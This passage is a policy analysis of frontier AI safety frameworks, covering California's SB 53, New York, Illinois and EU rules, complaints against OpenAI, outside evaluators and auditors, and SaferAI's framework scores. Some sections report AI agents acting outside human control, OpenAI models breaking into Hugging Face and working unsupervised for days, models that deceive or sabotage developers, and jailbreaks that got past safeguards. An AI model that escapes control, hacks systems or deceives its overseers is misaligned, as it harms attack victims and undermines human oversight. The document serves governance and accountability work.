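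A follower's position can also change with a single release. Kimi's score on the hacking test rose from 33% to 81% in one generation, even with the filter, so a promise that suited the earlier model would have been out of date when the new one came out. A small company can reasonably have fewer committees and shorter reports than Anthropic, but how hard it tests should depend on the model it is about to release. A developer like Mistral, which has one of the strongest open-weight models in the world and no published framework, therefore has little justification for a lighter promise.

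## When a published framework becomes a legal duty

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and made the largest developers' frameworks enforceable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable set of rules in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. New York, Illinois and the EU have similar rules. These rules largely let companies write their own commitments, so a company can later be held liable for breaking a commitment it copied from a competitor.

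### What California enforces

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from using models internally. The law doesn't specify how strict the approach must be, so a company could set its thresholds very high and still comply.

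With each new model, the company must publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework called for and their results. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. xAI rewrote its framework in June 2026 and, according to Zhu, had published no account of the changes by September. Unless xAI gave its reasons somewhere else, it probably broke the rule.

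Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The company may worry more about a lawsuit that forces it to hand over internal documents than about the fine.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework itself. A company that meant to run a test but didn't is therefore in breach, just like one that never intended to run it, though a court could treat the first case as less severe.

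Breaches of SB 53 are harder to detect than to punish. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to uncover violations. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not.

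### Which companies fall under SB 53

A developer has the full set of duties only if it meets two conditions. It must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

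A developer that passes the computing test but not the revenue test doesn't need a framework and isn't subject to the $1 million penalty, which applies only to large developers. It must still publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leave staff free to report dangers.

Companies seldom publish their computing totals, so parts of this table are estimates.

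| Company | Revenue above $500 million | Model above 10^26 operations | Full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Yes, counting parent companies | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | Yes | Not public | Depends on their largest model |
| Naver | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| G42 | Not public | Probably not | Probably not |
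| Cohere, Mistral | Probably not in 2025 | Very probably not | Very probably not |
| Magic | Very probably not | Very probably not | Very probably not |
| Alibaba | Yes | Not public | Unclear, and hard to enforce from California |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Not clear | Not public | Unclear, and hard to enforce from California |

Mistral Large 4 would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times the amount that would bring it under the EU's rules. That is far more tokens than any developer is known to have used on a model of its size.

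Magic's largest training run cost about $4 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed, that buys roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Magic reported strong results in September, but it could double that amount of computing five times and still be below California's threshold.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says the Illinois law builds on the other two and is the first of the three to require third-party audits. The dates and the New York terms in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the start date for the Illinois audits comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

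| Rule | Main coverage | Notable duty | Relief for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Follow the published framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Lighter duties below the revenue threshold |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Exemption from the framework duty below the revenue threshold |
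| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit duty covers only large developers |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, with a framework for companies that sign the Code | Simpler reports and governance, but the same tests |

RAISE allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Large companies may follow the strictest of the three state laws everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to do so, which would create something close to a national standard without an act of Congress.

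The EU's rules cover smaller models and companies than California's, because their computing threshold is a tenth as high and they set no minimum revenue. A start-up with one large model and hardly any customers can therefore be required to do a full risk assessment under EU law without needing a framework under Californian law.

Europe also has stronger powers to check what companies do. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €20 million in annual sales, the maximum is three quarters of a year's revenue,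 although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

Even so, the AI Office has to work largely with criteria that companies choose. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Another company could count the same refusal as a failure, report that its model was much less dangerous, and still say that it had evaluated the model's capabilities. A copied clause about testing seldom specifies how to count refusals.

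### How liability changes what companies write

A company that is liable for breaking its own framework has a reason to put less in it. With quarterly releases and two evaluators on each risk, the hypothetical lab fell almost 400 person-days a year short of what METR's template requires, or about two full assessments. If SB 53 applied to the lab and a court counted each missed assessment as one violation, the lab could owe up to $2 million a year.

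The lab could avoid the fines by hiring two or three more evaluators, which a company with $500 million in revenue could afford. It could also avoid them by deleting the commitment and publishing a short justification, which is much quicker. SB 53 does little to discourage deletion beyond making it visible.

Some evidence suggests that companies weaken their commitments once the law makes them enforceable, but none of it is conclusive. xAI removed both of its numerical limits six months after SB 53 made them enforceable, but it was also adopting the structure of the EU's Code at the time, which could explain the change. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but the same revision added regular risk reports and external review, which give a regulator more to enforce.

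The EU's Code discourages vague commitments by requiring measurable risk tiers, and an Illinois auditor will probably find such commitments hard to audit. A company subject to all these rules has less room to remove detail from its framework than one subject only to California's.

A company below the thresholds can promise a great deal at little legal risk. Magic or Cohere could publish the strictest framework in the industry without exposing itself to SB 53's penalties. The promise could still help with customers and investors, the kind of benefit Meyer and Rowan described.

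A small company still faces some legal risk, because ordinary consumer law has no computing threshold. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices by companies of any size. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order. Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53. All the defendants are large, but a small company that advertised tests it never ran could face a similar claim.

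When a company grows past SB 53's thresholds, its existing safety promises become legal duties unless it rewrites them. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 would take on the full duties on 1 January 2028. A takeover could bring those duties sooner, because affiliates' revenue counts. If Magic trained a large enough model and a big technology company then bought Magic, the new owner would have to honour or rewrite Magic's 2024 policy, including the promise to halt development.

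Until a company crosses the threshold, it can cut promises from its framework without giving the state a reason. A careful company will use that time to check whether it has the staff to keep each one. This would usefully remove promises that nobody could keep, but it could also remove good ones that the company would soon have been able to keep.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* report, the company said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that threshold.

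The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that this classification triggered a duty OpenAI had ignored. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said its tests, confirmed by its Safety Advisory Group, had not shown such autonomy.

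OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought OpenAI should at least have clarified the text before the release. Johnston's criticism is stronger, because a company that explains its rule in the document announcing the model has chosen the interpretation after seeing the result.

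The case also shows a disadvantage of caution. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence before calling the model High, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about.

The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reports several experts' view that the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but conceded that the text left room for argument, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the ones used in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

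But Johnston's older complaint had become harder to dismiss, because the models in the July attack had reportedly worked on their own for days, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range autonomy. That doesn't prove OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, since the July models were newer.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler allegation. OpenAI had published a second document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini and Nolan (2026) found no tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

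OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and had published results under it for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulation. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so results under it cannot fill that gap.

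OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would satisfy the promise to assess the models, but SB 53 also requires a published summary of the results. If OpenAI never assigned them, it broke the framework itself. The second complaint is stronger than the first because it depends mainly on whether a specific piece of work exists, and much less on the meaning of an ambiguous phrase.

### What the state has done

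In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither complaint is known to have led to a fine under SB 53, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke its framework.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the reporting rules of California's SB 53. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now thinks California should have adopted SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

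California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can seek $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum, but it can also ask the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits.

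California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes a further accusation, that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

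OpenAI has lawyers, an advisory group and enough safety staff to write long reports on its models, yet it published two frameworks that do not match and ended up in public arguments about what each required. A small company that copied OpenAI's text would be in a worse position, because it could not ask the people who drafted a disputed sentence what they meant, as OpenAI could when critics questioned the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company would have to guess, and might have to defend its guess to the Attorney General.

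### Should small companies be exempt?

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The case for this is mostly about fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on a start-up than on Google. Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's competitors may not be able to absorb the kind of safeguards OpenAI has had to add. Requiring those safeguards of everyone by law could protect the largest companies from competition.

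In the same list of findings, however, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Magic's results suggest that this is already a practical problem, and a model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Because California requires both tests to be met, a company below the revenue threshold is exempt from the framework duty even if its model is dangerous. A developer could also deliberately stay just below a threshold. Few would turn down revenue to do so, but some might be tempted to split a training budget between two smaller models.

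Legislators have a good reason to keep using computing power anyway. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how many operations it will use, but it can measure dangerous abilities only afterwards, and a weak test may miss them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, considering whether companies can tell in advance that they qualify and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this process replaced an earlier plan to let the Attorney General make rules.

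The Carnegie Endowment's November report treats the thresholds as one of the main choices California has yet to make. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. They see SB 53 as a first step towards better evidence and want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. They also list the level of detail in frameworks as an open question. This matters at least as much as the thresholds, because if companies can comply with vague promises, covering more companies would mostly produce more of them. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian agency that receives incident reports, so it reflects the views of people close to the system.

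The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into law, but a less persuasive reason to exempt capable models from disclosure, since publishing the results of tests a company has already run takes little work. California could leave small companies exempt from the full framework duty and still require any developer whose model matches those of the large companies on public benchmarks to publish its biology and cyberattack test results.

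The White House has taken a voluntary approach with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the "morally binding" document that AI executives signed in September. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute in October, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The commitment places no burden on small companies for now. But if customers or legislators start treating it as the industry standard, small companies will again be under pressure to adopt commitments that much larger ones wrote for themselves.

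## Borrowing the missing capacity from outside evaluators and auditors

A company without enough staff to carry out its framework can try to get help from outside evaluators and auditors. They can test its models, check whether it followed its framework, or audit its safety work as a whole. The table shows what each service usually involves.

| | Outside evaluation | Compliance review | Full audit |
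|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Did the company do what its framework promises? | Are the company's safety claims true, and are its practices good enough? |
| Access | The model, usually through the company's servers | Internal documents, plus staff and systems in deeper reviews | Unreleased models, confidential records and staff |
| Time | Days to about three weeks | Varies with scope, ideally every year | A few weeks to several months, longer at the highest levels |
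| Cost | Nothing at METR, fees at commercial firms | Rises with the reviewer's time | About $300,000 to $600,000 for the simplest |
| Published | Whatever the contract allows | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A summary, while the board gets the full report |

### Testing a model

Before an outside evaluation, the company and the evaluator agree which dangers to test, which version of the model to use and what the evaluator may publish. The company then gives the evaluator access, usually through an API (a connection that lets software query the model), and the evaluator runs the tests and reports the results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists several uses for outside evaluations, including confirming a developer's own tests and doing work for which the developer lacks expertise or staff. A small company mostly needs the added expertise or staff, because it may have no tests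 of its own to confirm.

Even leading developers give testers little time. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed nine outside testers that one developer used before release, including SecureBio for biology and Apollo Research for deception. None had continuous access for more than three weeks, whereas the Code of Practice expects at least 20 working days by default. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that by July 2026 some testers had only days and often shared a single, capped connection. A small company could easily offer better terms if it was willing to delay release.

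Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

The company also needs staff to answer the outside evaluators' questions and fix faults in the test version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that wider access could strain frontier companies' internal capacity. The strain would be worse at a lab with three in-house evaluators.

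### Checking whether a company kept its word

A compliance review checks whether a company does what its safety framework promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how one could work. The company first breaks each promise into specific, checkable steps called controls. If it promises to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threat model every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls and reports any that the company failed to carry out.

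This method would suit Magic's policy. A reviewer could ask for the LiveCodeBench scores and the reports to the board, and probably find out within days whether Magic had passed its 50% limit and what it did next. xAI's current framework would be much harder to review, because the reviewer would first have to work out what xAI means by an "acceptable" risk.

How much a reviewer can find out depends on the evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes describe how the company intends to govern itself, and internal reports describe its procedures. To learn what staff do in practice, the reviewer has to interview them and watch them work. Checking technical safeguards also requires test results, system logs and access to the models.

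Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The big accounting firms know how to run a review and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know the technology but had never done a compliance review. Pairing the two would fill both gaps but cost more. Reviews may be too expensive for smaller companies, because some costs, such as negotiating terms and supervising what the reviewer sees, don't shrink with the size of the review.

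In the cheapest kind of outside review, an accounting firm reads high-level documents, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays a release. At G42, such a review could confirm that the governance board exists and meets, but probably not that anyone runs the tests in the framework. A small company would do better to pay for a detailed review of its three or four most important promises.

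Anthropic and G42 had both committed to compliance reviews by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues recommend a reviewer that does no other paid work for the company. G42 should also avoid using SaferAI or METR as reviewers, even unpaid, because both helped with the framework they would be reviewing.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further, with an auditor who would use confidential evidence to verify a company's safety claims and would also judge whether its practices are good enough. The auditor would agree the scope with the company, gather and check the evidence, let the company correct factual errors, and write a report. The board would receive the full report, and the company would publish a summary after the auditor confirmed it was fair.

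The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system, reads some internal documents, interviews key staff and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. At the next level, the auditor spends months repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking how staff made decisions. The two highest levels would need continuous monitoring, and neither was ready for use in January 2026.

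Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year above that, though they call these figures very uncertain. Magic's largest training run cost about $4 million, so an audit at the lowest level would add 8% to 15% to that cost, and one at the next level at least 25%. Magic can afford this, but some start-ups can't, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies without the capacity for even a basic audit might not launch their products.

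A small company may get more from a basic audit than a large company does. At a company with dozens of models, an auditor can approve the best-known product and never see a riskier internal version. If a company has only one main model, an audit of that model covers most of what the company does. But a basic audit can miss abilities that require skilled elicitation, and a company with few evaluators is likely to have missed the same ones.

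### Who uses outside evaluators now

Outside evaluators work mainly with the companies that need them least. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the involvement of DeepSeek or Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

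METR's deeper work has also concentrated on a few leading companies. Besides reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participants. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

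Among companies with little internal capacity, xAI has the best-documented record of outside testing. It once named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester of Grok 4, and it has given METR access to models, though METR lists no report on Grok. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to evaluate models from xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft before release.

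METR, Apollo Research, the UK institute and CAISI are not known to have tested any model from Magic, Naver, Cohere or G42 before release. Brundage and colleagues were not aware of any such testing of Chinese models either, and described Mistral's use of outside assessors as variable. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission once it is out, but that is too late to affect the decision to release it.

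SpaceX, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Because xAI belongs to SpaceX, an auditor could give it the scrutiny that its own safety team was too small to provide.

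### The shortage of evaluators

Smaller companies will have to compete with these six for the same people. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK institute more than 100 technical staff.

Whether that is enough depends on the service. Suppose each of the twelve companies with frameworks had an outside evaluation every four months, with two evaluators assigned to each of four risks for 20 days, as in the hypothetical lab. Those 36 evaluations a year would take 5,760 person-days, or the work of about 35 evaluators. The field has that many people, although few of them are virologists and many are busy with the leading companies.

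More demanding oversight would soon exhaust the supply of qualified evaluators and auditors. A Massachusetts proposal would require yearly compliance audits and independent risk evaluations about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system.

Deep access also ties evaluators to one company. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees. Irwin reports that six METR staff will get this access, which could be more than a quarter of METR's staff on the January estimate. METR lists nine model reports from 2025 but only two from 2026, when it also carried out two broader risk assessments. This suggests METR is examining fewer companies more thoroughly, which leaves less time for a newcomer.

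The location of evaluators is another obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the field as concentrated in well-resourced places. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for evaluation, are in the United States or Britain. Naver and G42 would need evaluators who can also test models in Korean or Arabic.

The supply of outside evaluators is starting to grow. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. California passed a law in September that lets evaluators earn an official designation by demonstrating their expertise and independence, though it doesn't require developers to hire a designated evaluator. The designation should be especially useful to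 small companies, which may not know enough to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

### What a company can't buy

No outside evaluator can stop a release unless the company has agreed to wait. Under the options Homewood and colleagues describe, the company decides in advance which failures would cause a delay, and may still act only on findings it agrees with. Government evaluators are similarly limited. The UK institute has no power to impose decisions on companies, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out. A small company could promise not to launch until its evaluator had reported, but someone inside would still have to keep that promise when investors wanted the product released.

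The company also has to handle most daily security itself. A security firm can attack the company's defences, certify them and watch for intruders overnight, but the company's own staff decide who can access the weights and whether to revoke that access when someone leaves. A certificate offers little protection against an employee who copies the weights a month after it is issued. Outside reviewers also create some risk, because they see sensitive material. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

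The company also needs people who can understand a finding and act on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found universal jailbreaks and other ways past Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies then strengthened those safeguards.

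Both companies had engineers who knew the safeguards well enough to repair them. A start-up that received the same report might have nobody who could tell whether a repair had worked, and the evaluator might already have moved on to another client. Before it pays for outside testing, a company should therefore hire at least one person who can check repairs.

### Sharing the work

Small developers could reduce their costs by sharing tests. Public benchmarks are free, but developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, so evaluators keep some of their best tests private. Several small developers could jointly pay for a private set of biology tests and a virologist to interpret the results. Each developer would still have to run the tests on its own models and decide what to do about a bad score.

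Joining the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is less promising. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least a year. If membership depends on this definition, a company far behind the leaders may not qualify. Such a company can still read the Forum's published advice.

Government testing is a better fit, because taxpayers pay for it and the testers don't depend on the developer for income. Canada, France and South Korea, the home countries of Cohere, Mistral and Naver, belong to an international network that runs joint tests. Brundage and colleagues don't list the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based, as a member. Governments have limited staff too, and may reasonably test the most capable models first.

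Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Smaller companies would then depend on standards written by their largest rivals, and Cohere's Aidan Gomez objects to this. The concern is serious if the body sets paperwork or security rules that only large companies can afford. It matters less for the tests themselves, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is useful whoever wrote it.

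Evaluators can also become too dependent on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it still depends on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluators.

Paying auditors adds a financial conflict of interest. In other industries, rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. An evaluator with a yearly income of $3 million would exceed both limits if $500,000 of it came from one audit. A large accounting firm could lose that client with little effect on its income, but it would probably know less about AI.

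In an article about the White House agreement, Avani Desai, whose assessment firm Schellman sells AI assurance, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. They also suggest studying other ways to pay for audits, including an industry-wide levy. If each company paid in proportion to its revenue, a start-up with few sales could get an audit for very little, and the auditor would not depend on the start-up's goodwill. The body running the levy would still have to decide whose models to audit first.

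## What comparisons across companies show

Until auditors start work, outsiders have to judge most AI companies by what those companies publish. Several studies have done this for many companies at once, which helps show whether Magic, Naver, G42 and xAI are typical. Some studies measure only what companies promised, while others look for evidence of what companies did, though most of that evidence also comes from the companies.

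### How the twelve frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI graded only the text of each framework, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for a full and firm commitment, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The overall score gives equal weight to four parts: identifying risks, setting limits on them, treating them with safeguards and tests, and governance. SaferAI deliberately set the standard well above current AI practice, so low scores were to be expected.

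| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards and tests | Setting limits | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
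| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

The scores follow company size only loosely. Magic, Naver and Cohere, all far smaller than the American technology giants, have the three lowest scores. But Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which are among the richest companies in the world, score about half as high as Anthropic and OpenAI. G42 scores higher than all three, and higher than Meta and Google DeepMind.

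G42's third place should be treated with some caution because SaferAI, which graded the company's framework, also helped write it, as SaferAI discloses in the study. Even if the grading was fair, advisers who also design the criteria know what a high-scoring text contains. Without G42, the best score among the smaller companies is Magic's 11%.

A company can also get a high score on a criterion for a weak commitment. SaferAI gave Naver 90% for how often it would test its models, close to Anthropic's 100%, although Naver's timetable was only a goal and Naver has since deleted it. Half of the twelve companies SaferAI graded, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks.

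### Who is responsible, on paper

Governance has some of the lowest scores in SaferAI's results. Eight of the twelve companies score 0% for having a dedicated risk executive, and only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scores above 25%. Seven score 0% for involving internal auditors: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA almost certainly have internal auditors for their accounts, but their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI safety.

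Smaller companies do comparatively well on governance. G42 comes second in this area overall, and it is the only company to describe a management committee for AI risk in any detail. Naver ties with OpenAI at 90% for board oversight. Describing a committee takes much less work than building a test for biological weapons, so governance is the part of a framework where a small company can most easily look as good as a large one.

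A company can have governance in place and still get a low governance score. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that might review its decisions, but SaferAI graded a later version that refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The score fell because the later version left out the names, though the councils may still meet.

### What more copying could achieve

SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Cohere could copy those commitments in a few days of editing and go from last place to 20 points ahead of Anthropic. It would then be promising to test as often as Anthropic, elicit capabilities as thoroughly as OpenAI, secure its systems in as much detail as Amazon, and bring in outside auditors every year like G42.

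Such a framework would be much harder to carry out than any of the twelve. The invented lab's three evaluators already had almost no time to spare. If the lab copied every leading clause as well, its score would rise, but its record of keeping promises would probably get worse.

Copying would improve some parts of a framework more than others. In governance, a company that copied the best clause on every point would score 75%, against a median of 20%. In setting limits on risk, it would score only 39%. According to SaferAI, this is because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to organise risk committees and audits, whereas some of the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they will accept.

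Another gap, which would be easier to fill, is that none of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators report without interference. All score 0% on that criterion. METR's template has a clause that limits how long a lab can delay publication, so on this point a company would do better to copy the template than any competitor's framework.

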